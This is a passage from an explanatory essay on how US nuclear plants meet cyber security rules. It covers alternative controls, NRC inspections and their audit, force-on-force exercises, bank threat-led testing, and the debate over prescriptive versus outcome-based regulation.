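The password control needs an alternative. A password would stop a stranger who reached the controller from changing its settings, and individual passwords would help show who had changed them. The locked cabinet can keep the stranger out, and a log of who borrowed the key gives a rough record of who did what. Neither the cabinet nor the log helps much if an honest technician connects an infected laptop. A password wouldn't help much there either, because the technician would type it in, so the plant also has to rely on its laptop controls. If the plant explains this in the record, it seems to have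 a reasonable case. NEI uses similar reasoning about locked cabinets in its 2023 paper, but only to justify letting plants change passwords less often.

Even with the lock in place, the plant still has to analyze any flaw later discovered in the controller's software. In 2022 NEI asked the NRC to comment on a paper about newly discovered software vulnerabilities. The staff's reply, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Feedback and Observations Regarding NEI's White Paper*, makes no regulatory findings. However, the staff would not accept "protected with physical security" as a reason to leave a device out of a plant's vulnerability program. They also disagreed in part with NEI's claim that attackers cannot exploit network vulnerabilities in a device with no network connection, because a laptop connected to the device can provide a route.

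### How often to repeat a check

Some controls require the plant to do tasks such as changing passwords or checking for unauthorized connections at fixed intervals. NEI's 2023 paper takes the strict view that changing any element of a control, including the interval, means using an alternative control. A plant that wants to do a monthly check every two months therefore has to justify the change. The template lists nine possible grounds, including NRC orders, license requirements, operating experience, new technology and comparisons with other plants. Operators had no guidance on how to use these grounds until the 2023 paper.

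The industry complains that the checks can themselves cause trouble. In one case NEI describes, a plant had to reboot a pair of redundant servers to change their passwords. The reboots sometimes caused a memory fault that staff could fix only by restoring the system from a backup, so the plant regularly gave up its redundancy to follow a security rule. At another plant, an engineer recorded a new password incorrectly and then left the company, and staff had to take the device out of service to reset it. Elsewhere, someone plugged a keyboard into an aging computer for a routine configuration check and broke the port.

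NEI therefore wants operators to be able to schedule these tasks for when a device is already out of service for maintenance. It expects extensions beyond normal maintenance intervals to be very rare and to require specific reasons, such as dangerous radiation levels or a hurricane. It also wants operators to get credit for other protections. For example, if security officers patrol an area every shift and check the tamper seals on unused ports, NEI argues that these patrols can replace the periodic check for unauthorized connections, because they address the same threats and happen more often. That is a good argument if the officers are trained in what to look for and have a procedure for reporting it, and NEI makes both a condition.

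NEI sent the paper to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in July 2023 and asked for a public meeting and a written response. According to the NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2023), the two sides met that September in a session closed to the public because it would involve security information. The NRC's *Notice of Public Meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI)* (2023) announced a public meeting for December 14, at which the agency would give its feedback. Neither notice indicates how much of the paper the staff accepted.

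The NRC does accept that intervals can change. Inspectors following its *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (2026) check that recurring tasks happen at the listed frequency or within "the evaluated alternate control frequency". It is harder to say what kind of evaluation is good enough. In comments on the vulnerability paper, NRC staff objected to NEI's proposal that operators take credit for protections their plans already required, such as access authorization, behavioral observation of staff and security rounds. The intervals paper relies on several of the same protections. The staff were discussing a different task, so their comments don't settle the dispute over intervals, but a similar objection could apply. If a plant already had to both lock its cabinets and change its passwords regularly, it is not obvious why the lock should justify changing the passwords less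 often. NEI could fairly reply that some passwords matter much less than others, and that a fixed interval doesn't account for the difference.

### 147,000 decisions

Assessing 147 controls for one controller is manageable, but a plant with 1,000 CDAs has 147,000 determinations to make before any grouping. At ten minutes each, they would take 24,500 hours, or about twelve people working full time for a year. Ten minutes is plenty for the wireless control on a device with no radio, but not nearly enough for the password control. Given this workload, some of the explanations that inspectors read in 2017 and 2018 may well have been thin.

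The industry's main remedy is NEI 13-10, which sorts devices by the consequences of an attack on them. The first version, NEI (2014), divided critical digital assets (CDAs) into "direct" and "indirect". An indirect CDA is roughly one whose failure or compromise the plant would detect before it could harm a protected function. Revision 2, also from NEI (2014), included minimum protection criteria, assessments for whole classes of direct devices, and a section on emergency functions that a plant can maintain by other means. For example, if staff can use a telephone when a digital notification system fails, an attack on that system matters less. Revision 5, from NEI (2017), included guidance on applying the operational and management controls to indirect devices, emergency equipment and the "balance of plant", mainly the equipment that turns the reactor's heat into electricity.

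According to NEI's 2023 paper, devices outside the direct category have a minimum baseline that may include only some of the recurring controls, and even a direct device may need only some of the recurring technical controls if it is simple enough. The invented controller is probably direct, because it operates a cooling valve, but it is very simple. If 300 of a plant's 1,000 devices needed the full list, the number of full determinations would fall from 147,000 to 44,100, and the plant would assess the other 700 devices against the lighter baseline.

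The NRC has accepted this approach. Its endorsement package (NRC, 2017) includes Revision 6 of NEI 13-10, which is 183 pages long, so operators still have to do a fair amount of work to determine how far they can reduce their analysis. The NRC later accepted several NEI papers proposing further changes to the treatment of safety, security, emergency and balance-of-plant equipment. In a May 2022 letter, Sampson (2022), who directed the NRC division responsible for physical and cyber security policy, also found Revision 7 of NEI 13-10 acceptable.

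The categories also affect which devices inspectors examine. Inspectors may leave out low-consequence devices and limit moderate-consequence ones to a tenth of the sample. This approach depends on the plant having sorted its devices correctly. In their comments on the vulnerability paper, the NRC staff noted that indirect devices sometimes connect to direct ones. A flaw in an indirect device could then give an attacker a route to a direct one, so the staff said plants must screen indirect devices for new vulnerabilities too.

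The addenda to NEI 08-09 changed the controls themselves. Addendum 1 deleted several, including one on losing a function when a single device fails, which NEI considered redundant because of existing reactor design requirements. It added specific alternatives to others, for example for devices that cannot send their logs to a central system. It also changed a rule on disabling accounts after 31 days without use, because technicians may not log in to some devices for two years. Where a device has no central account management, staff instead review its accounts whenever they access the device in a way that could change those accounts.

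The template's example architectures had isolated all security devices from less trusted networks, including the radios and telephones that guards need to call the police. Addendum 1 also let this equipment keep two-way connections, subject to other controls. It stopped requiring automated vulnerability scans of working equipment, because they can disrupt it, and allowed a vulnerability assessment instead.

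In comments on the vulnerability paper, NRC staff said that Addendum 2 describes ways to detect, respond to and recover from attacks. They said Addendum 5 requires operators to address vulnerabilities that score above 7.0 in CDAs or above 4.0 in the defensive architecture on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. The stricter threshold for the architecture makes sense because a failure there could expose many devices at once.

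### How close this comes to a performance requirement

The plant deciding what to do about the controller's missing password is in much the same position as the pool owner choosing between a fence and a locked cover. It has to keep unauthorized people from changing the settings, but it can choose how. It can also rule out some controls and sort devices by consequence, which lets it spend less effort where an attack is impossible or would do little harm. In these respects, a plan based on a prescriptive list can work a lot like a performance-based requirement.

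The plant has to compare its alternative with the listed control it replaces, not with the attacker described in the design basis threat (DBT). If the listed control was weak, a weak substitute may be good enough. The plant also has to explain any departure from the list in writing, and an inspector may reject the explanation, but it does not have to explain why a control applied as written would help.

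Several alternatives may also depend on the same safeguard. The plant might use the locked cabinet in place of the password control, the control on locking idle sessions and the check for unauthorized connections. Each explanation could be sound on its own, yet somebody with a copied key would defeat all three. The NRC staff wrote in their vulnerability comments that an attacker within the DBT would almost certainly not rely on a single vulnerability. The plan's separate commitment to defense in depth should help, but section 3.1.6 does not require the plant to work out how many of its alternatives share a safeguard.

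## What checking controls shows, and what testing against an attacker shows

An NRC inspector might notice that one locked cabinet is being used in place of three controls, but only if the inspection sample includes the device inside. Under Inspection Procedure 71130.10, which the NRC reissued in March 2026, the sample at each plant is only three critical systems, meaning systems that carry out or support a safety, security or emergency function. A team of two inspectors and one outside specialist examines them during a one-week visit every three years, and the NRC budgets about 70 hours for the inspection.

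Until the end of 2025, the visits took place every two years, and each team had a second specialist. NRC staff justified the longer interval in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) by arguing that plants now comply better than they did at first, but acknowledged that it could delay the discovery of weaknesses that plants do not find themselves.

### What an inspector examines

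Inspectors choose one system that is safety-related, one that is "important to safety" and one that serves plant security. For the first two, they can use the plant's risk model, which estimates how likely various equipment failures are to damage the reactor core. The NRC suggests using the Birnbaum value, roughly how much the yearly chance of core damage would rise if a given component failed. A value above one in a million counts as significant. Security systems have no such number, so inspectors consider how the plant would have to compensate for losing one.

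The team concentrates on what has changed since the last visit. If nothing has, it can search a public database of software flaws for equipment that may have developed a problem anyway. It then reviews the plant's records, interviews staff and walks around the site. For the valve controller in the earlier example, an inspector could ask for the service laptop's scan records and the written case for using a cabinet lock instead of a password. Inspectors also check that the barriers between networks are still in place, that staff assess changes to devices before making them, and that contracts with suppliers include security requirements.

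Most of these checks compare the plant with its own cyber security plan, but one concerns whether the plant's controls still protect its CDAs against attacks up to the DBT. The operator must analyze this at least every 24 months, or at whatever interval the plan specifies. It does the analysis itself, on a sample of devices and controls, and the inspector judges whether the analysis was appropriate. The analysis may draw on audits, maintenance records and feedback from law enforcement, so the operator can complete it without anyone simulating an attack.

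The inspectors must also verify that the plant can still detect attacks, respond to them and recover. But they may skip the more detailed review of incident response, which includes checking whether the plant has tested its response in the past year.

A sample of three systems can easily miss a serious weakness. If five of a plant's 100 critical systems had one, inspectors who picked three systems at random would miss all five about 86 percent of the time. In practice, inspectors favor important and recently changed systems, which should improve their chances of finding the weaknesses that matter most. But it also makes them less likely to visit an old system that nobody has touched for years.

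### The optional test

The procedure also lets an operator demonstrate its defenses by staging a cyber attack on a virtual copy of its network. NRC inspectors watch the test at least 120 days before the on-site week. If they find it adequate, they can treat several parts of the inspection as complete, including the review of the defensive architecture and the operator's own analysis of whether its controls work.

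To judge adequacy, the NRC mainly asks whether the operator documented and submitted the results of its testing program, and whether the test was authentic and realistic. The second question requires the virtual network to match the real one reasonably well and the attack to challenge it. Neither question mentions the DBT. An inspector might well consider it when deciding what is realistic, but the procedure sets no minimum for the attackers' skill, time or knowledge of the plant.

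The reward for volunteering is modest. The inspection budget falls from about 70 hours to 45, and since the NRC bills operators by the hour, the operator saves the cost of about 25 hours of inspector time. That is probably much less than the cost of building a convincing copy of a plant's networks. Several plants are allowed to share a test facility if it accurately represents each of their networks, which would lower the cost to each plant. The option has existed since at least December 2021, but the inspector general's 2026 audit of the inspection program does not mention a plant that has used it.

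If a test reveals a weakness, the operator must correct it. The inspectors leave the results out of their report because the NRC regards them as part of the plant's normal self-monitoring. Leaving them out gives operators less reason to stage an easy test, but it also means outsiders would not learn how the attacks went.

Operators can also volunteer performance metrics, although these do not shorten the inspection. One counts unauthorized portable devices connected to a CDA. Another counts accounts that stayed active too long after an employee left or changed jobs. A third counts incidents in which malicious code got past a boundary device undetected. The plant can count only the incidents it discovered later, so a score of zero could come from excellent filters or from poor monitoring.

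### What the inspector general found

The NRC Office of the Inspector General audited the inspection program between May 2025 and February 2026. The auditors interviewed NRC staff, inspectors and contractors, surveyed operators, analyzed past findings and followed one inspection, at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, from planning to final report. They concluded that the program was "fundamentally robust and adaptive", and by "robust" they meant that it had qualified inspectors, workable processes and enough resources. Because the audit evaluated the inspections, it is only indirect evidence about whether a plant could stop an attacker.

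Between January 2022 and September 2025, inspectors identified 339 deficiencies involving 73 of the 147 controls in the industry's template. The other 74 may be working well, but inspectors may also have looked at them less often or found them harder to fault.

Some operators told the auditors that many findings came from unclear guidance and from inspectors applying their own interpretations. The auditors saw something similar at Beaver Valley, where the plant and the inspection team repeatedly discussed how to evaluate particular controls. The auditors attributed the problem to the guidance, which lists the controls but gives little detail on how far a plant must take each one or how to judge it. Operators learn what the NRC expects mainly through conversations at inspections and conferences, which nobody records.

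After each inspection, NRC staff hold a meeting called the Cyber Security Issues Forum to compare the findings with those at other plants. The inspecting region may change or drop a finding as a result. These comparisons should make inspections more consistent, but operators may not understand why a finding has changed. Inspectors may need the forum's help, since eight of the 24 qualified for cyber work had less than a year's experience.

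The auditors also found duplicated paperwork and late requests. Nine of the 11 operators who answered the survey said the first request for documents asked for unnecessary or redundant information. The NRC already had some of it, including the cyber security plans. Of the 109 initial requests analyzed, 64 percent went out later than the standard 120 days before the visit, and a few gave the plant as little as eight days to reply. Inspectors often sent a third round of questions on the Friday before the inspection, when many plant staff were off work. At Beaver Valley they sent it on the Wednesday, and staff there said they felt better prepared.

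The most important of the nine recommendations called for supplemental guidance on the controls, including how to evaluate whether a control is effective. According to the online version of the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s (NRC) Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026), which tracks the recommendations, the agency's staff partially agreed in a reply on July 10, 2026. The staff said they had deliberately set no specific criteria for the controls, to leave the industry some flexibility. They also saw no need for further changes to Regulatory Guide 5.71 or NEI 08-09 to address the recommendation, although the agency had published a draft revision of the regulatory guide for other reasons less than three weeks earlier.

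Instead, the staff pointed to new screening questions that help inspectors decide whether a deficiency is more than minor. They promised to review the consistency of inspections after the first 18 months of the new cycle, with a target date of September 30, 2027. The inspector general accepted this plan and will close the recommendation after checking that the staff have completed the review and made any appropriate changes. The recommendation on document requests is already closed because the NRC has shortened the first request and set clear dates.

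The review of consistency would be useful, but the auditors had also asked how to judge whether a control works. Agreement between inspectors doesn't show this, because they can agree about a control that a competent attacker would quickly get around.

The number of findings is also hard to interpret. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, 26 cyber inspections in 2025 produced 41 of the 61 findings from all security inspections at power plants. No other area produced more than six. Cyber security may be the weakest part of plant security, or there may be more findings because a list of 147 controls gives inspectors many chances to find something wrong. Nearly all the security findings were of very low significance.

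### How the NRC tests guards and barriers

The NRC tests a plant's physical security with mock attacks. In the force-on-force exercises it ran through 2025, inspectors first studied the plant's defenses and ran tabletop drills on a mock-up of the site. They then wrote attack scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with advice from serving members of U.S. Special Operations Command. A mock adversary force with capabilities drawn from the DBT carried out the scenarios against the plant's guards. Both sides used simulated weapons, while a second set of guards protected the plant.

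The attackers try to reach and "destroy" a target set, which is a minimum combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause significant damage to the reactor core or expose spent fuel. The NRC has used four labels for the result:

| Result | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The plant carried out its protective strategy effectively | 30 |
| Marginal | The guards saved the complete target set but lost part of it before stopping the attackers | 1 |
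| Ineffective | The plant did not show that it could carry out its strategy effectively | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something went so wrong with the exercise that the inspectors could not judge the outcome | 0 |

These figures cover exercises at power plants and one fuel facility. Three more exercises did not take place, two because of bad weather and one because of a lapse in federal funding. From 2018 to 2025, between zero and two exercises a year were ineffective.

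An exercise of this kind tests how the parts of a defense work together. A plant might have a good fence, good cameras and well-trained guards and still lose because the guards take too long to reach the right door. Inspectors who checked each of these separately could miss that. The exercise is still fairly artificial, because the defenders know it is coming, the weapons are not real, and time-outs interrupt the fighting.

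The penalty for an ineffective result has also been light. The NRC has treated it as a "Green" finding, the lowest of its four grades of significance, and the operator has had to correct the problem.

### Changes to the exercises

The NRC has run force-on-force inspections since 1991. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), plants had one every eight years before the September 11, 2001, attacks and every three years afterward. Federal law now requires an exercise at least every three years that simulates the DBT as far as practicable. It also requires the NRC to limit any conflict of interest that could affect the results.

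In February 2026 the NRC staff proposed dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective" and no longer treating a poor result as a finding in its own right. They argued that the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over the scenarios, and that the artificial features of an exercise can distort the result. They also proposed letting operators write the scenarios, with the NRC choosing the targets, the attack routes and the adversary's capabilities, and approving the final version. The drawbacks they listed included uneven scenarios and a perception that plants were designing their own tests.

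The commissioners approved most of this in April. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), they rejected the staff's plan for two NRC-run exercises in one visit and kept one, plus an inspection of a plant-run exercise. After the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will stop running exercises and only observe one run by the plant. Jeremy Groom, acting director of the NRC's reactor office, told Nuclear News that the agency would still choose the target and that operators' knowledge of their own sites would make the scenarios more realistic.

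Groom may be right about realism. An engineer who has worked at a plant for 20 years probably knows better ways into it than a visiting inspector does. But that engineer's employer would prefer the guards to win, and dropping the labels would make it harder for Congress or the public to notice if the scenarios became easier.

The NRC staff also plan to use an industry-developed scoring method that limits how many of the adversary's capabilities a scenario can combine, to avoid scenarios too complex for a private guard force to handle. They conceded that this could create a perception that exercises do not test the full DBT, and that perception would be correct for any single exercise the limit made easier.

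The rule the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in June 2026 concerns the training that plants run themselves. It would cut the required number of tactical response drills from four a year to two. Each member of a guard shift would have to take part in a force-on-force exercise once every three years instead of once a year. Every plant would still hold at least one full exercise a year, but a particular guard could go almost three years without taking part in one. The agency reasons that plants have mature training programs and that full exercises are the most expensive part of them.

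The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, objected to the proposal on the day it came out, though on other grounds. In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), its director of nuclear power safety, Edwin Lyman, argued that the aim was to save reactor owners money. He objected mainly to two provisions. One would relax what guards have to prevent, so that a plant could meet the rule even if an attack released more radiation than the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The other would let plants rely on local police, who may arrive late and lack the training. (The proposal would require a plant that relied entirely on outside responders to get the commissioners' approval first.)

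Lyman's first objection also applies to testing. If the rule allows a worse outcome, an attack that would once have counted as a defeat for the guards may count as a success for them, even if both sides do the same things. UCS's *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* argues more broadly that industry pressure has led the agency to spend a decade undoing improvements it made after 2001.

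### Why reactors have no cyber version

The cyber inspection procedure requires nothing comparable. The test on a virtual network comes closest, since it involves a simulated attacker and a result that inspectors can observe, but the operator decides whether to hold it.

The main obstacle to testing the real equipment is that a successful test attack could do real harm. A guard "killed" in a laser-tag exercise is unharmed, but a safety controller that crashes during a test is out of service, and the plant may need it. A plant can put a second guard force on duty during an exercise, but it can't as easily install a second set of safety systems. The attack could also trigger an unplanned shutdown, or leave behind a changed setting that nobody notices until the next emergency. Even an automated scan can disrupt working equipment.

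A copy of the network avoids these problems, and testers can break it as often as they like. But it leaves out much of what an attacker would use, such as a technician who plugs in an infected laptop, a supplier's update that nobody checked carefully enough, or a copied cabinet key. A controller from the early 1990s may also be hard to reproduce faithfully. Plants might be able to test some real devices during refueling outages, when they need fewer systems, but they would have to confirm that every device was back in its original state before restarting the reactor.

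### How banks test live systems

Financial regulators have gone further with threat-led tests, which are authorized, simulated cyber attacks modeled on a named type of attacker. The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. A bank and its regulators first agree which important services to test. A specialist intelligence company then studies who might attack that bank and how, and writes scenarios based on those groups. Another team of specialists carries out the scenarios against the bank's live systems, and only a few of the bank's employees know about the test. The bank and its regulators then agree how to fix the weaknesses it found.

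The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The attackers typically have around three months, and afterwards they review the attack with the defenders. The test has no pass or fail result. Since January 2025, European Union law has required financial firms that regulators select to undergo a threat-led test at least every three years. American reactors also have cyber inspections every three years.

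The NRC's DBT sets one level of attacker for every plant, while the attacker in the banks' tests is based on current intelligence and varies from firm to firm. This keeps the tests up to date, but it makes it harder to compare two banks or to say what level of attack either could withstand.

The results for individual banks are confidential, but the British regulators publish summaries of recurring weaknesses. Most are mundane. They include weak passwords, excessive access rights, badly configured or unpatched systems, staff who fall for deceptive messages, and monitoring that fails to spot the intruders. The nuclear lists have controls for nearly all of these, and the banks presumably had rules about them too. The tests showed where an attacker could exploit a failure to follow those rules in practice.

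Banks can test live systems partly because they can usually recover from a mistake. If a tester accidentally takes a payment service offline, the bank can restore it and compensate its customers. Such an outage is harmful, but less so than disabling a reactor's cooling.

### How much a few tests can show

Tests against an attacker have a statistical problem, which is that there are never very many of them. Suppose an attacker has the same chance *p* of succeeding in every test, and no test affects the next. The chance that the plant stops *n* attacks in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the 95 percent upper bound on the attacker's chance of success:

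*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true chance were higher than this, a run of *n* successful defenses would happen less than 5 percent of the time.

| Tests in a row without a successful attack | Upper bound on the attacker's chance of success | Time needed at one test every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent | 3 years |
| 3 | 63 percent | 9 years |
| 10 | 26 percent | 30 years |
| 59 | just under 5 percent | 177 years |

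A plant that has stopped three test attacks in a row may be excellent, but a plant that stops only half of attacks would also stop three in a row one time in eight. A plant tested every three years would need about 175 years of tests to bring the upper bound on its failure rate below 5 percent.

Pooling the plants helps a little. The defense was ineffective in two of the 33 exercises in 2025, or 6 percent, and the equivalent calculation gives an upper bound of about 18 percent. That calculation assumes all the sites are equally good, which they surely are not, and an average for the whole fleet doesn't identify which plant would lose.

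Suppose a plant checks its controls instead, and each of the 147 works 99 percent of the time. On average, about 1.5 controls are failing at any moment (147 × 0.01 = 1.47). If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one control is failing is about 77 percent. A plant that counts each control separately on each of 1,000 devices would have around 1,470 failures at once.

These numbers don't show that the plant is insecure, because defense in depth is meant to keep one failure from becoming a disaster. If an attacker has to get past three independent controls, each of which fails 1 percent of the time, all three will be down together only once in a million. But if all three rely on the same locked cabinet and the lock fails 1 percent of the time, the figure is one in a hundred, which makes the plant 10,000 times as exposed even though each control is just as reliable. An attack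 on the cabinet would reveal which situation the plant is in, but a list of working and failing controls would not.

Attackers also adapt, which undermines both calculations. The formula for tests works reasonably well for a batch of identical valves, because one valve's failure doesn't affect how the next one performs. But an attacker who fails to get in through the network may spend the next year working on a supplier, and three successful defenses against one kind of attack are little evidence about a different kind. The plant also fixes the weaknesses that each test reveals, so a result from nine years ago describes a defense that no longer exists.

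Similarly, using the 1 percent failure rate for controls means treating failures as accidents. A capable attacker looks for a control that is already down, causes one to fail, or takes a route that no control covers. That attacker cares less about the average number of failures than about whether any combination of them opens a path to something important.

### What the absence of reports shows

Section 73.77 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) regulations requires plants to notify the agency of cyber events that harmed, or could have harmed, a protected function. The NRC stated in June 2026 that no plant has ever filed a notification under this section, so there are no such reports of real attacks to use as evidence alongside or instead of inspections and tests.

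The lack of reports under section 73.77 does not mean that nothing has happened. According to the NRC, plants have instead reported incidents through its older channels for safety and security events, which it now proposes to make the official route. Plants also cannot report an intrusion they haven't detected, and an intruder gathering information for later use would try hard to stay undetected.

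Even a record with no successful attacks would be hard to interpret without knowing how many capable attackers had tried. That number is *n* in the formula above. If *n* is zero, the plant's clean record is compatible with any value of *p*.

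## The arguments for listing controls and for setting outcomes

Neither inspections nor a clean record can establish how secure a plant is, so much of the debate is about which kind of rule ought to work better. People also disagree about which kind American reactors have now. The NRC presents the aim of 10 CFR 73.54 as a performance objective. *Cybersecurity Regulations, Design and Licensing* (Rowland, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, describes practice at existing reactors as a "Prescriptive, controls-based, check-list approach".

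### One framework, two descriptions

The two descriptions are compatible because the NRC was describing the rule, which leaves the method open, while the Sandia researchers were describing what operators do to follow their cyber security plans. Rowland has some stake in the contrast, since he was the lead author of the NRC's draft guide for newer reactors, which the slides present as a more flexible successor. Still, "check-list" is a fair name for a plan that lists 147 controls, even if operators can replace some of them.

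People also use the labels "prescriptive" and "performance-based" inconsistently outside nuclear power. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) was meant to compare the two kinds of regulation, but avoids both terms for that reason. It instead classifies rules by whether they require an action (a means) or a result (an end), and by whether they address one contributor to the danger (micro) or the danger as a whole (macro). The table combines examples from the study and from slides by Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, with the nearest equivalents for reactors.

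| Type | Common label | Example from another field | Nearest equivalent in nuclear cyber security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | Prescriptive | Protect steel pipelines from corrosion with a low electric current | Scan for malicious software every week |
| Micro-ends | Performance-based | Provide lifeboat places for 150 percent of the workers on an offshore platform | Ensure that an alternative control deals with the threat behind the listed one |
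| Macro-means | Management-based | Set up and run a safety management program | Analyze the plant's digital systems and run a cyber security program |
| Macro-ends | General duty | Design and maintain a facility so that it does not release hazardous substances | Protect the plant against cyber attacks up to the DBT |

What belongs in the bottom row depends on what counts as the whole danger. If the whole danger is a release of radiation, a cyber attack is only one possible cause, so the duty to protect against cyber attacks belongs in the second row.

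The National Academies found that people often call management-based rules performance-based, because both kinds leave firms free to choose their methods. But a firm can satisfy a management-based rule without demonstrating any result. Much of 10 CFR 73.54 is management-based, including its requirements for analysis, training and a written plan.

In the wider debate, reactors are evidence of what operators do when a regulator sets an objective and also accepts a ready-made list as a way to meet it. They are much weaker evidence of how operators would cope with an objective alone.

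### The case for a list

Inspectors can check a listed control quickly. According to the National Academies, the American offshore oil regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities. They carried out over 20,000 inspections a year, about 160 each. Because they worked from a checklist, they could visit several facilities in a day. Britain and Norway, where each offshore operator must make its own case that it is safe, needed relatively large staffs to oversee fewer than 500 facilities. Canada's pipeline regulator could take almost a year to audit one operator's management systems. In a 70-hour cyber inspection, the NRC would have little time to judge an original argument about a whole plant.

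The things inspectors can check easily may not be the things that matter. The National Academies compare this to a drunk who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. They raise it as a problem with outcome rules, since a regulator may choose an outcome because it is easy to measure. A list of controls can have the same problem, since it is much easier to confirm that a cabinet is locked than to find out how many other protections depend on the lock.

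A list also helps firms that would not know what to do without one. When the federal pipeline regulator extended its management-based rules to local gas distribution, it brought in hundreds of small utilities. Many complained that they lacked the engineers to design their own programs and would rather be told what to do. The regulator eventually helped develop software for them, called SHRIMP ("Simple, Handy, Risk-Based Integrity Management Plan").

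This argument is weaker for reactors, whose operators have large engineering staffs and a trade association that writes guidance. But an engineer who knows a lot about pumps may know little about malicious software. The larger pipeline companies disliked detailed rules because the rules kept them from using solutions they considered better.

Lists also appear to treat firms alike, since every firm gets the same instructions. That is an advantage for an operator that worries about an inspector's personal preferences. But the same control can improve security a lot at one plant and very little at another. Disputes over what the 147 controls require have also shown that the same instructions do not guarantee equal treatment.

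Lists have another advantage when the attacker's assumed capabilities are secret. Technicians and suppliers without security clearances can still follow an instruction to scan a laptop, so the regulator does not have to clear everyone involved, but they cannot check whether the instructions match the attacker. This advantage is useful but hardly decisive, because an outcome rule does not require publishing the attacker's capabilities either, as the NRC's mock attacks on plant guards show.

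Perhaps the best argument for a list is that it sets a minimum standard, though this is only useful if the listed controls are reasonably sound. The National Academies give the example of corrosion in steel pipelines. Engineers understand the cause, and one remedy works under a wide range of conditions, so American and Canadian regulators require it. Some cyber precautions are similar. It is hard to imagine a plant that would be better off letting visitors plug their own USB drives into a safety system, and a regulator gains little by asking every operator to work this out for itself.

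### What full compliance leaves open

Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, examined three such minimum standards: the Internal Revenue Service's standard for agencies that hold federal tax data, the payment card industry's standard, and one of NERC's cyber standards for the electricity grid. Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security, divided up the work so that at least three read each standard line by line. They looked for anything that could leave an organization insecure even if it complied fully, and kept only the problems on which the readers agreed.

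They found 148 problems and rated three as extremely high risk, 25 as high, 60 as moderate and 60 as low. They then showed 49 of the problems to four experts who worked with the standards. A problem counted as "confirmed" if an expert had seen it or its consequences in practice, and as "plausible" if the expert had not seen it but agreed that it could arise.

| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Checked by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
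|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax data | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electricity grid | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

Some of the problems are omissions. The tax standard let technicians restore a system from a backup without first checking whether an attacker had infected the backup. The card standard did not count passwords as sensitive authentication data. It also required extra audit checks of firms that had installed automated monitoring, so a firm could avoid the checks by not installing any. In the grid standards, the researchers could not find a requirement to keep a separate system for testing software updates. They cite a 2008 incident in which an update shut down a nuclear plant. A reactor that follows Regulatory Guide 5.71 would not have this gap, because the guide requires testing before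 installation.

Forty of the 81 problems in the tax standard were in a section that the IRS had copied from older versions of SP 800-53, which was also the NRC's main source. One was the requirement to change passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down near their desks. Stevens and colleagues concluded that the IRS had forced agencies into a worse decision than they might have made on their own. Reactors did not necessarily inherit all 40 problems, because the NRC rewrote many of the controls it borrowed, but its guide does suggest regular password changes.

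The study has limits, and some of them make the standards look worse than they are. The researchers assumed that an organization did nothing beyond the standard, and they read each standard without its companion documents. This probably explains much of the grid result, where the expert, who had helped write the grid standards, confirmed only one of nine problems and said that other NERC standards covered some of the gaps. The researchers also deliberately favored the more serious problems when choosing the sample for the experts, so 36 out of 49 is not an estimate for all 148. On the other hand, the experts made their living from these standards and may have been reluctant to criticize them, and the survey did not ask them to look for problems the researchers had missed.

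More importantly, the study had no comparison group. It shows that the minimum standards leave gaps, but an organization with no standard at all might have many more.

Firms may also do no more than the rules require. All four experts had seen auditors go through the standards line by line, and the compliance team and several technicians needed about four months to prepare for one audit in New York City. The grid expert had audited facilities that did exactly what the standard required and nothing else. He blamed the penalties, which can reach $1 million a day and apply even when a utility reports its own violation. Adding a server to store security logs may make a utility safer, but it also gives auditors another device on which to find violations.

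*Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022), a later survey of 40 security professionals from six essential sectors, is more encouraging. Thirty-seven said their organizations did more than the standards required, and only ten thought compliance was enough to provide even baseline security. But the participants were found through personal contacts, mailing lists, social media and referrals, and people who volunteer for a half-hour survey about security are probably more conscientious than most. Their answers are also beliefs about their own organizations, which outsiders could not fully verify.

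Neither study measured whether organizations that comply suffer fewer breaches. Stevens and colleagues mention the retailer Target, which auditors certified as compliant with the card standard in September 2013, two months before a massive breach. This example shows only that compliance doesn't guarantee security. To learn whether a standard prevents attacks, researchers would have to compare breaches at similar firms with and without it. Such firms are hard to find because those that comply tend to differ from the rest in many other ways.

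There is just as little causal evidence for outcome rules. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) warns against treating them as a panacea and describes the reasons in their favor as "largely theoretical and conjectural". The National Academies reached a similar conclusion about all the types of rule they studied. Evidence is hard to gather partly because disasters are rare, so a regulator could wait decades to see whether a change in the rules had made any difference. The arguments for both outcomes and lists therefore have to be judged mostly on their logic.

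### The case for an outcome

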